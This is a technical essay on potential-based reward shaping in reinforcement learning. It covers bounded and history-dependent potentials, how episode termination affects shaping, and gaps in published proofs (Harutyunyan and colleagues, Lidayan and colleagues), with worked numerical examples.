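The proof dropped the term γᵀΦ(s_T) because it tends to zero as T grows when the potential Φ is bounded. If Φ grows as fast as γᵀ shrinks, the term does not tend to zero.

Consider an endless chain of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In s₀ the agent can stay or step right, and after that it can only step right. Let Φ(sₙ) = γ⁻ⁿ. At γ = 0.9 the potentials are 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, reaching about 37,600 at s₁₀₀. Each step right earns

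γ × γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − γ⁻ⁿ = 0,

so an agent that walks forever gets a total shaping reward of 0. Staying in s₀ earns γ − 1 at every step, which adds up to (γ − 1)/(1 − γ) = −1. Now suppose the task rewards staying, with small payments that are worth 0.5 in total if the agent stays forever, and gives nothing for walking. Staying has a composite return of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and walking has 0. Staying for a while before walking also gives a negative composite return, so an agent trained on the composite return walks away at once and gives up the 0.5.

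The telescoping sum is still correct here. After T steps of walking, its last term is γᵀ × γ⁻ᵀ = 1, which cancels the −1 from the starting state. If the agent stays where it is, the last term shrinks to zero and the −1 remains. Limiting the size of each shaping reward would not have helped, because none in this example exceeds 1 − γ in magnitude. The potential has to be bounded, or at least grow slowly enough that the last term still shrinks to zero. With Φ(sₙ) = n, for instance, the last term after 100 steps of walking at γ = 0.9 is only about 0.003.

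This problem can arise only if there are infinitely many states or the potential keeps growing during training, because a fixed potential on a finite set of states always has a largest value.

### Episodes that end

Most experiments divide training into episodes that end either in certain states or after a set number of steps. If an episode ends after N steps, the total shaping reward is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on the agent's choices because they affect where and when the episode ends.

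Grześ gives an example with two exits. The agent starts in a state with potential 0. One exit has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the first exit whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use is.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Both steps out then have a shaping reward of 0, so the first exit is worth 0 and the second 100. Two similar rules fail. Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward for actions taken *in* a goal state to be zero, but the episode ends on arrival, so that rule doesn't constrain the goal's potential. Grześ had earlier proposed a shaping reward of zero for the step *into* the goal. This fails if, for example, each exit has a waiting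 room in front of it, with a potential of 1,000 for the room before the worthless exit and 10 for the room before the good one. Under the earlier rule, the route to the worthless exit is worth 1,000γ and the route to the good one 10γ + 100γ = 110γ. With zero potential at the exits, the agent loses 1,000 or 10 on its way out, and the routes are worth 0 and 100γ.

A single constant potential for all exits is also safe when there is no discounting, since every run that ends then gets the same amount. With discounting, it is unsafe because the amount depends on when the agent exits. At γ = 0.9, a constant of 100 is worth 90 to an agent that leaves after one step and 81 to one that leaves after two, so the agent has an incentive to hurry that was not part of the original task.

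The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode, even if the last state is an ordinary one. Without it, in the corridor of five squares, an agent that walked to the exit got a total shaping reward of 2, and an agent still at the screen when time ran out got −2. If the potential is set to zero at the end of every episode, the first agent gets 1 for the step to square 4 and 0 − 4 = −4 for the step out. The second gets −2 for walking to the screen and 0 − 1 = −1 at the final step. Both totals are −3, the negative of the starting potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes finite horizons, which researchers use for computational reasons, as a source of bias in shaping.

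Some algorithms can benefit from the leftover term. R-max learns a model of the environment and plans as though every state it has not sampled often enough leads to the highest possible return, which drives the agent to explore those states. In planning, a run ends when it reaches one of these unknown states. Grześ shows that if all unknown states have zero potential, shaping has no effect on where R-max explores. Positive potentials direct the agent to the more promising unknown states first, and R-max stays optimistic as long as no unknown state has a negative potential. True terminal states still need a potential of zero.

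### Shaping as a first guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Suppose two agents start with the same table of Q-values, except that the second agent's table has Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The first agent receives both the task reward and the shaping reward, while the second receives only the task reward. If both have the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout.

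Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves the entry for the latest state and action a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received. Suppose α is 0.5, the first agent's table starts at zero, and both agents move from B to C in the loop. The first agent receives a reward of 0.8, so its entry goes from 0 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second agent's entry starts at Φ(B) = 1 and its value for C is 2, so its entry goes to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 1) = 1.4. Both entries rise by 0.4, so they still differ by Φ(B).

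The same thing happens at every later update. The first agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as reward, and the second has the same two terms in its table. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so agents that choose by comparing Q-values behave identically. This holds whether they always take the action with the highest value, sometimes pick at random instead, or choose actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between Q-values.

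So a fixed potential helps the agent as a good first guess would, and experience gradually corrects the guess. This is useful when the designer knows roughly where the goal is, but a guess made before training cannot direct the agent to whatever it has explored least.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential that changes as the agent learns can do this. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

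F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each potential enters the sum once on arrival and once on departure with the same value, so the sum telescopes as before. Later work extends the argument to potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen.

When the agent leaves a state, the program has to subtract the same potential it added when the agent arrived, even if that state's potential has since changed. If the program looked up the current value instead, the two terms would no longer cancel, as happened with the bug in the corridor's table of potentials.

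Researchers had assumed that an agent could not settle on a policy before its potential stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and an episode ended after 1,000 steps if it had not arrived. One agent had no shaping. Another got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time it entered a state. A third got random potentials between 0 and its distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, all three kinds of agent learned the 41-step route, though the two with shaping took longer.

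This supports the theorem under conditions chosen to be unhelpful, but it only weakly tests the effect of how episodes end. The potentials were drawn uniformly between 0 and 50, so they averaged 25 wherever an episode ended, and the leftover term favoured no particular ending.

The equivalence with initial Q-values no longer holds, because values set before training cannot include later changes to the potential. This affects only exploration when there is one agent, but with several agents it can also affect which joint policy they learn. Devlin and Kudenko also tested a game in which one agent first chooses between a safe outcome worth 5 and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The agents settled on the best joint policy less than a tenth of the time without shaping, and more often with random potentials. They never settled on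 mismatched actions.

Shaping in such games preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. The set is preserved only if the potentials are zero when the game ends. Grześ stopped a version of the same game after two moves and gave the mismatch a large enough potential to turn it into an equilibrium.

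### Potentials attached to actions

Often a designer knows which action is good and has no number to give to the state. Forbes and colleagues recount how Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to this case in 2003, with a potential for each pair of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is about to choose. The agent therefore has to add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose the task Q-values in a state are 5 for left and 4 for right, and the potentials are 3 and 0. After training with shaping, the Q-values are 2 and 4, and an agent that simply takes the larger one goes right. Adding the potentials back gives 5 and 4 again.

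Potentials on actions can also have the opposite effect from what the designer intended. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage action a in state s and sets Φ(s, a) = 1 and every other potential to 0. Without discounting, taking the action then earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To make this reward positive, the expert would also have to raise the potentials of the state-action pairs that follow, which requires knowing where the action leads.

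### The failed conversion of arbitrary rewards

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to let the expert state the reward she wants, R†, and have the program find a matching potential. Alongside the ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second table Φ(s, a), which estimates the discounted sum of −R† under its current policy. When this table has converged, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

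which rearranges to γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward is then equal to the expert's reward on average. Since Φ changes during training, they combined the results for actions and for time-varying potentials, and concluded that shaping lowers the Q-values by Φ₀(s, a), the table's initial entry. If the table starts at zero, there would be nothing to add back and the agent could use its Q-values as they are.

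They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the expert rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to keep collecting the reward without reaching the goal. The agent with the converted reward learned faster than one with no advice. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the converted advice also beat the other methods. The advice was good in both tasks, so neither tested the effect of misleading advice.

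Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Harutyunyan and colleagues had summed the shaping rewards from time 0, which gives the right result only for the agent's first state and action. For a choice at time t, the sum starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a), and by then the table is no longer zero. This leftover term can differ between actions, unlike the −Φ(s, t) left by state-based potentials, which is harmless because it is the same for every action.

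The leftover is also as large as the expert's reward. After convergence, −Φ(s, a) is the discounted sum of R† that the agent can expect from that point on, so the composite Q-value is the task Q-value plus the value of the advice, just as if the designer had added R† directly to the task reward. A method that gives the agent an arbitrary reward in full and compares actions without correcting for it cannot also guarantee that the reward has no influence.

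Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and a bad expert gave a reward of 1 for every move away from it. With a discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal that alternates forever between stepping away and coming back collects 1/(1 − 0.3²), about 1.10, from the expert, slightly more than the reward for reaching the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration at the start of training. Agents that added Φₜ(s, a) back to their Q-values did.

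However, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice when the expert was good and rewarded moves towards the goal. Because Φ learns the negative of the advice, good advice keeps pushing its values further below zero. The Q-values still reflect earlier, less negative potentials, so adding back the latest potentials makes the recommended actions look worse than they are. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed PIES, an algorithm that leaves the reward unchanged and gradually reduces the advice's influence on the agent's choices to zero.

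The conversion would have suited exploration bonuses poorly even if its proof had been correct. Forbes and colleagues note that the second table can converge only if the expert's reward is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors are not fixed in this way, so the table has no fixed values to converge to.

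## Potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen

The 1999 theorem covers shaping rewards that depend only on one transition, but visit counts, prediction errors and many other bonuses also depend on what the agent did earlier in training. According to Forbes and colleagues, this is why potential-based shaping did not apply to many intrinsic rewards.

Lidayan and colleagues solve the problem by enlarging the state to include everything the agent has seen. Any bonus is then a function of the state, and the telescoping argument applies again. It now guarantees that shaping does not change which learning algorithm is best, but even that algorithm can settle on a poor policy in a particular environment.

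### Learning as a decision process

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent doesn't know which MDP it is in. It has a prior p(M), which gives a probability to each MDP M it might face, such as every maze of a certain kind. The BAMDP's state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the agent's current state in the unknown MDP and h is its history, the sequence s₀a₀r₁s₁… of every state, action and reward since training began. The agent uses h to update the prior to a posterior p(M | h). The BAMDP's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over that posterior.

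Lidayan and colleagues trace the idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959, while *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) credits Duff with introducing BAMDPs in 2002. Some versions keep only the posterior and drop the rest of the history. The posterior is enough to compute the bonuses in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which are functions of the agent's current belief. But visit counts can't be recovered from the posterior, because they keep rising in an environment the agent already knows while the posterior stays the same.

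A policy in a BAMDP chooses actions based on the current state and the history, as does a learning algorithm. Q-learning, for instance, summarises its history in a table and uses the table to choose actions. Every learning algorithm is therefore a policy in the BAMDP, and its return is the reward it collects while learning, averaged over the MDPs in the prior. An algorithm that maximises this average is called Bayes-optimal.

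Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each bite gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush, or back, costs 5. With probability 0.1 the bush gives 150 per bite, and otherwise it gives nothing. At γ = 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar tries the bush, it either stays there forever or pays 5 to crawl back to the weed, so from the moment it reaches the bush it can expect

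0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637.

Trying the bush, including the crawl there, is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600. The Bayes-optimal algorithm therefore tries it, even though the bush is empty nine times out of ten.

Many common algorithms would not make the trip to the bush. Lidayan and colleagues model them as planners that treat their present beliefs as final and look for the best fixed policy. Such a planner assigns a value of 420 to staying at the weed, 280 to moving to the bush for good, and −100 to alternating between the two, so it stays at the weed and never learns what is on the bush. The trip is worthwhile because the agent can look at the bush and then decide what to do, but none of the fixed policies includes that option. A bonus for gathering information can compensate for this.

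### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the optimal value V\* of a BAMDP state into two parts to define what a bonus should reward. The *value of opportunity*, V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩), is the value of being in s with only the initial beliefs. The *value of information*, V\*(⟨s, h⟩) − V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩), is the change in value due to what the agent has learned since.

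At the bush, the value of opportunity is 637. After one bite, a caterpillar that has found food is in a state worth 3,000, so its information is worth 2,363. A caterpillar that has found nothing is in a state worth −5 + 0.95 × 420 = 394, so its information is worth −243. The value of information can therefore be negative after bad news, but its expected value over the two outcomes is about 18.

The split holds by definition, so no experiment could refute it, but it helps diagnose why a bonus fails. Each common bonus approximates one or both kinds of value, and it misleads the agent where the approximation breaks down. The cases below come from Lidayan and colleagues' survey of bonuses.

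| Added reward | Value it stands in for | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Information | A random screen, which causes large errors but teaches nothing useful |
| Visit counts | Information | A screen with an endless supply of new, useless pictures |
| Policy entropy | Information | A robot that overextends its joints because doing so adds variety |
| Points scored | Opportunity | A race that the agent should win, but where it crashes itself to collect points |
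| Penalty for surprise | Opportunity | A driverless taxi that avoids Times Square because the adverts are unpredictable |

Empowerment combines both kinds. Lidayan and colleagues write it as H(a|s) − H(a|s, s′), where a is the agent's action and s′ the next state. The first term is high when the agent tries many actions, which helps it learn. The second term lowers the reward when the outcome doesn't reveal which action the agent took, as when a predator has caught it. This explains why agents with an empowerment bonus have walled themselves off from lava or hidden in a small corner, even though a corner offers few choices.

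The same analysis shows why a bonus can work well in one domain and badly in another. A penalty for surprise helps a taxi if the surprising things are other cars. Calculating either kind of value exactly requires solving the BAMDP, which is intractable except in small problems, so designers have to judge whether a bonus suits their domain.

### The history potential

A history potential Φ(h) assigns a number to each history. The shaping reward at step t is

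F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ₋₁ is the same history without its last step. Lidayan and colleagues call such a reward a BAMPF, short for BAMDP potential-based shaping function. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, had already used potentials of this kind to speed up planning in one family of algorithms, but according to Lidayan and colleagues they did not prove that the 1999 theorem carries over.

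One of Lidayan and colleagues' examples sets Φ(h) to the number of different states visited so far. In the corridor without an exit or a time limit, with γ = 0.99, the agent starts in square 3 with a potential of 1. If it steps to square 4, it earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. If it then visits no new squares, each later step earns 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, and these small penalties gradually offset the reward for the discovery. The discounted total is 0.98 − 0.99 × 0.02/0.01 = −1. An agent that never leaves square 3 earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, which also gives a discounted total of −1.

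The general proof uses the same telescoping sum as the one for potentials on states. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(h_T) − Φ(h₀).

If the potential is bounded, its contribution to the return in the long run is −Φ(h₀), which the algorithm can't influence. This holds in every MDP the agent might face, so it also holds on average over the prior. Every learning algorithm's composite return is therefore its task return minus the same constant, and the same algorithms are Bayes-optimal with or without the potential. An algorithm within ε of the best composite return is also within ε of the best task return.

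### The condition on the last term

Lidayan and colleagues don't state that γᵀΦ(h_T) has to shrink to zero, but the theorem depends on it. Without this condition, every bonus would qualify as a BAMPF. Given any bonus F, set Φ(h₀) = 0 and then

Φ(hₜ) = (F(hₜ) + Φ(hₜ₋₁))/γ.

Rearranging gives F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁), as the definition requires. This construction is always possible because each history has exactly one predecessor. In an ordinary MDP, a state can have many predecessors, which may require different values for that state's potential.

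With a bonus of 1 for every step in front of the screen and γ = 0.9, this gives potentials of 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72 after the first three steps, and about 376,000 after a hundred. The last term of the sum then approaches 10, which is the total discounted bonus for an agent that watches forever, so none of the bonus cancels. As with potentials on states, the designer has to check that the potential is bounded or grows slowly. The number of different states visited meets this condition even in an infinite environment, because it rises by at most 1 per step.

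Learning again from stored transitions can also break the cancellation. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against keeping the stored potential for the start of a transition while recomputing the one for its end. Recomputing both with the current potential is consistent, but the agent then learns from a series of problems with different shaping rewards.

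### Why the converse is harder to prove

Lidayan and colleagues also claim the converse, that any added reward that is not a BAMPF changes the best learning algorithm in some BAMDP. Their proof follows the one from 1999, in which a competing action receives a task reward of Δ/2, where Δ is the error in the candidate potential. The 1999 proof worked because F was fixed before the task rewards were chosen and so could not depend on them.

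The history records task rewards, so adding Δ/2 to an action's task reward changes the history after that action and may change any bonus that depends on it. The published proof does not account for this. It sets the competing action's task reward to r′ + Δ/2, where r′ is the task reward of the other action, but calculates the later bonuses as if the history had recorded a reward of 0.

A simple bonus shows that the gap matters. Let F(hₜ) = rₜ, so that the agent receives every task reward twice. This doubles all returns and leaves the best algorithm unchanged in every BAMDP. Yet F is not the discounted change of any bounded potential, since its total depends on what the agent does. With r′ = 1, the proof's construction gives Δ = 1 and task rewards of 1.5 and 1 for the two actions. The proof gives their composite returns as 1.5 and 2, which would reverse their order. The correct returns are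 3 and 2, because F also doubles the first action's reward.

The argument holds for a bonus that ignores the recorded rewards, provided that the potential form fails at the first step of training. The construction starts the agent in the state where the failure occurs, so it doesn't cover failures that appear only later. The useful half of the theorem is unaffected, so a designer can still rely on a bounded history potential, but the proof doesn't show that every other bonus is dangerous in some environment.

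### Added rewards are not evidence

The theorem assumes that the history contains only task rewards. The agent, or the program training it, adds F separately, and F has no effect on the posterior. Lidayan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the function F is known from the start, so receiving it provides no information about the environment.

Suppose the caterpillar receives a bonus of 150 the first time it bites into the bush, and its history records only the sum of bonus and food. If it doesn't know about the bonus, it will mistake an empty bush for a full one. The assumption rules out this confusion, but many ordinary agents learn from the sum. In that case, the theorem still identifies the best algorithm for the composite return, because the sum is a function of the history. It does not imply that a given algorithm, such as Q-learning, will behave equally well when it receives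 the sum.

The assumption fits meta-learning, where an outer program, the meta-learner, searches for a good learning algorithm by trying variants on many sampled environments. The inner algorithm receives only the task rewards, and the meta-learner evaluates it by the composite return.

### Algorithms that look a limited number of steps ahead

No real system optimises over an unlimited future. Lidayan and colleagues call an algorithm k-step optimal if it maximises the expected return from step 0 to step k and ignores everything later. If an algorithm is k-step optimal for the composite return, its regret, meaning the task return it loses compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm, is at most

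2γᵏ(Φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)),

where Φ_max and R_max are the largest magnitudes of the potential and the task reward.

The Φ_max part comes from the leftover potential at the end of the k steps. This potential lies between −Φ_max and Φ_max and is multiplied by a discount factor of at most γᵏ, so the algorithm gives up at most 2γᵏΦ_max of task return to improve it. The rest of the bound covers rewards after step k. In the worst case, the Bayes-optimal algorithm receives R_max at every later step while the other algorithm receives −R_max, a discounted difference of 2γᵏR_max γ/(1 − γ). Strictly, the leftover potential should have a factor of γᵏ⁺¹ instead of the γᵏ in the published proof, so the bound is slightly loose but still valid.

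With γ = 0.99, Φ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, the bracket is 10 + 99 = 109.

| k | Bound on regret | Part due to the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.8 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 1.43 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Task returns here lie between −100 and 100, so the bound rules out little at k = 100 but is tight at k = 1,000. Less than a tenth of the bound comes from shaping. Most of the possible loss comes from ignoring the distant future, and that loss would be the same without any added reward.

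### The two-armed bandit

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a small meta-learning problem called a two-armed bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms, that give random rewards. One arm, chosen at random, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other did so with probability 0.1. The inner agent, a recurrent neural network, had 10 pulls to find and use the better arm before a new bandit replaced the old one. It saw its last choice, the reward from that pull and the number of pulls left. The researchers measured regret as the total shortfall in expected reward compared with always pulling the better arm. An agent that chooses at random has a regret of 4.

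Without shaping, the meta-learner at first produced agents that switched arms too much, and only gradually produced agents that switched less. To speed this up, the researchers counted how many times the agent had pulled the first arm that gave it a reward. In one condition they used this count as the history potential, and in another they gave the meta-learner the count itself as a bonus after every pull. They ran each condition with 10 random seeds.

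The meta-learner found low-regret agents sooner with the potential than without shaping, and it still converged to the optimal strategy. When given the direct bonus instead, it converged to agents that kept pulling the first winning arm regardless of later results, and it never reached the optimal regret.

Suppose the worse arm gives a reward on the first pull, which happens in one bandit out of 20. Under the direct bonus, each further pull of that arm raises the count by 1 for that pull and all later ones. Switching to the better arm raises the expected reward by only 0.8 per pull. The best policy for the composite return therefore stays with the worse arm, even if the agent is certain that the other arm is better.

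Early on, the potential also favours the first arm to pay out. The experiment used γ = 0.8, so an agent that wins on its first pull and stays with that arm earns shaping rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, followed by increasingly negative ones. The researchers set the potential to 0 after the tenth pull, following Grześ, so the last reward is 0 − 9 = −9. The discounted sum of all ten rewards is exactly zero. It is also zero for an agent that switches arms, so the two agents' returns differ only in the payouts from the arms.

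The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of the direct bonus, because the count can reach 10 while an arm's reward is at most 1, and the researchers did not rescale the count. In a problem this small, a low enough weight would make the direct bonus harmless, but the designer would have to find that weight, whereas the potential is safe at any weight. The researchers also chose a count that corrects a flaw they had already seen in the unshaped agents, so the experiment is better evidence that history potentials are safe than of how much a typical one speeds up learning.

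### A good learner can still end with a poor policy

A Bayes-optimal algorithm explores only when it expects exploration to increase its return. If the caterpillar's discount factor is 0.8, staying at the weed is worth 105 and trying the bush is worth about 100.5. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore never tries the bush, even though in one environment out of ten the bush gives seven times as much reward per bite as the weed. A history potential preserves Bayes-optimal behavior, so adding one would not change this.

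A more practical difficulty is that the theorem applies to reward over the agent's whole lifetime, but most reinforcement learning algorithms optimize the return of a single episode. Suppose the potential is the agent's latest prediction error, which after long training is 0.875 at the screen in the corridor and about 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that ending an episode at the exit earns 0.5 more in task reward than ending it at the screen, and ignore discounting. An episode that starts with a potential of 0 and ends at the screen earns 0.875 in shaping rewards, so its total return is 0.375 higher than that of an episode that ends at the exit.

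The agent loses the 0.875 again on the first step of the next episode. An algorithm that plans over its lifetime takes this deduction into account and goes to the exit. A program that compares policies one episode at a time ignores it, because the deduction is the same whichever policy the program tries next, so the program can end every episode at the screen and lose 0.5 each time. Lidayan and colleagues therefore consider prediction error an acceptable potential for meta-learning but not for ordinary reinforcement learning.

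Bahrpeyma gives a more general form of this warning. If a potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, stored experience or current policy, the guarantee applies to a process that includes them, and the best policies of the original MDP may still change. Setting the potential to zero after every episode would prevent that change, but it would also cancel the reward for a discovery while the agent still has the knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues object to this cancellation when the potential measures information, and for ordinary training they rely on potentials that never decrease and have a fixed upper limit.

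## Bounded potentials that never decrease

For episode-by-episode training, Lidayan and colleagues propose a history potential that never decreases and has an upper bound. The agent can still earn a bonus by raising the potential, but the bound limits the total increase over all of training.

Suppose the potential in the corridor is the number of different pictures the agent has seen on the screen since training began, and there is no discounting. Each new picture earns the agent a bonus of 1. The screen shows eight pictures at random, so the agent needs an average of about 22 steps in front of it to see them all, after which it gets no more bonuses from the screen.

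### The theorem and its proof

Let G be the task return of one episode, π\* a policy that is best for the task, and πₜ a policy that maximises the composite return of an episode starting at training step t. The theorem states that if the potential is bounded and never decreases, then for every ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, at every later step t,

E[G under πₜ] > E[G under π\*] − ε.

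This guarantee is weaker than the one for potentials on states, which holds exactly and from the first step. Here, the best policy for the composite return may be bad early in training, and later it is only guaranteed to be within ε of the best.

The proof starts with an episode of N steps that begins with history hₜ. The bonuses telescope, so the expected composite return of a policy is

E[G] + γᴺE[Φ(h_{t+N})] − Φ(hₜ).

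Neither Lidayan and colleagues nor *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) sets the last potential to zero. The leftover term can then change which policy is best, but the theorem limits how long it can do so.

The term Φ(hₜ) is the same for every policy because the history up to the start of the episode is fixed. Shaping can therefore favour one policy over another only through γᴺE[Φ(h_{t+N})], the expected discounted potential at the end of the episode.

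A potential that never decreases and is bounded above must converge. From some step H onwards, it therefore has less than ε left to rise, so under the policy that the algorithm runs, the expected potential at the end of the episode is below Φ(hₜ) + ε. Under any other policy, the final potential is at least Φ(hₜ), because the potential cannot fall. The algorithm's policy therefore gains less than γᴺε more from shaping than any other policy does. If it has the highest composite return, its task return must be within ε of the best.

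### What goes wrong without each condition

Suppose the screen in the corridor shows a new picture at every step. The number of pictures seen still never decreases, but it is unbounded. Even in the thousandth episode, the agent earns 1 for each step at the screen, so the potential has the same effect as the fixed bonus for square 1, and the agent does best by watching for most of the episode. Such a count was safe over a whole discounted lifetime, but an episode ends before discounting can shrink the last term.

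A bounded potential also fails if it rises and falls. For example, using the latest prediction error as the potential failed when the agent could end every episode at the noisy screen.

The theorem does not hold for a bounded potential that only decreases, even though such a potential also converges. Suppose a designer wants the agent to be careful and lowers the potential by 1 the first time the agent enters an unfamiliar room. The room contains a task reward of 0.5 in every episode, and there is no discounting. Entering for the first time has a composite return of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and staying out has a return of 0. An agent that maximises the composite return of each episode therefore never enters, and it misses the task reward of 0.5 in every episode even though its potential never changes. The proof fails because the best policy for the task would lower the potential, and nothing bounds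 that drop.

Finally, the proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Suppose the potential has settled at 10, γ is 0.99 and episodes last up to 200 steps. The shaping rewards add up to 10 × (0.99²⁰⁰ − 1) = −8.66 over a full episode, but only −7.01 if the agent ends the episode after 120 steps. Leaving early therefore gains 1.65, however long the agent has trained, so the agent leaves even if staying for all 200 steps would earn an extra task return of 1.

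Lidayan and colleagues fix this by giving the agent, at the last step of a short episode, all the shaping rewards it would have received if the episode had continued with the history frozen. In practice, they multiply the last potential by γ²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where k is the step at which the episode ends. For an episode of 120 steps, the factor is 0.99⁸⁰, about 0.45. The total is then −8.66 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to hurry. Zeroing the last potential needs no adjustment for length, and Forbes and colleagues point out that it works even if episode length varies freely.

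### The agent has to run the policy in question

The theorem is stated for any policy that maximises the composite return at step t, but the proof bounds the rise in potential only under the policy that the algorithm runs. The bound need not hold for a policy that the algorithm never tries.

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 levers in undiscounted episodes of a single pull, and its potential is the number of different levers tried so far. Lever 7 gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give none. After trying 60 levers, the agent settles on lever 7 and stops exploring, so its potential converges to 60. But pulling one of the 40 untried levers would still give a bonus of 1, which exceeds the reward from lever 7. The policy with the highest composite return is therefore to pull an untried lever, and its task return is 0. This remains true at every later step, so no step H satisfies the theorem's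 claim for an ε of 0.4.

The agent in this example behaves correctly, and only the theorem's statement is wrong. The theorem becomes correct if it also requires the agent to run a policy with the highest composite return in each episode. Such an agent would pull the 40 remaining levers one after another, giving up 0.5 each time, and then go back to lever 7 for good.

Bahrpeyma restates the theorem without this condition. He argues that once the potential's increments have fallen below ε, it can no longer give an advantage of more than ε. But in the lever example, an advantage of 1 remains even though the increments have fallen to zero.

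The added condition also limits how useful the theorem is to a designer. Suppose that lever 83, which the agent has never tried, gives a reward of 10. An agent that stays with lever 7 is not maximising either return, so the theorem does not apply to it. A bounded potential that never decreases keeps the bonus from misleading an agent that has learned to maximise composite return, but it does not make the agent explore enough to learn this.

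### From a single training run to an average

The proof has another gap. It shows that the potential converges in each training run, then uses this to bound the *expected* potential at the end of the next episode. But the expectation also includes rises that could have happened in that episode and did not. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per episode of making a discovery that raises the potential by 50, the expected rise is 0.05 per episode, even if the potential has been flat for hundreds of episodes.

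The following repair is our own and does not appear in the paper. Let B be the most that the potential can rise in total, and let

Dₜ = E[Φ(h_{t+N}) − Φ(hₜ) | hₜ]

be the expected rise over the next N steps, given how the agent actually behaves. Dₜ is never negative. In any run, add up the actual N-step rises starting from every training step t. A rise at one particular step falls inside at most N of these overlapping stretches, so the sum is at most NB. The expected sum of the Dₜ is therefore also at most NB. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, and the terms of a finite sum tend to zero. So with probability one, there is a step after which Dₜ stays below ε, as the proof requires.

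The same argument bounds the total task return lost. If we count only the stretches that begin at the start of an episode, they do not overlap, so the expected rises in potential add up to at most B. By the comparison in the original proof, a policy that maximises an episode's composite return loses at most γᴺDₜ of task return in that episode, so the expected loss over all episodes is at most γᴺB. In the lever example, the potential could still rise by 40, and the agent lost 40 × 0.5 = 20.

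If the potential can rise by 100 in total, the expected loss in an episode can therefore exceed 0.1 in at most 1,000 episodes on average. The bound doesn't determine when those episodes occur. The settling time H is random and depends on the algorithm. One agent may try every lever in its first hundred pulls, while another may ignore most of them for a million pulls and then start exploring, so a designer cannot tell from a flat graph of the potential whether it has settled for good.

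### One hundred levers

Lidayan and colleagues used a problem with 100 levers to compare a history potential, a bonus based on entropy and no bonus. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, using 32 random seeds. Each run was one uninterrupted lifetime with a discount factor of 0.9, and the network learned after every pull from a batch drawn from all the agent's experience so far.

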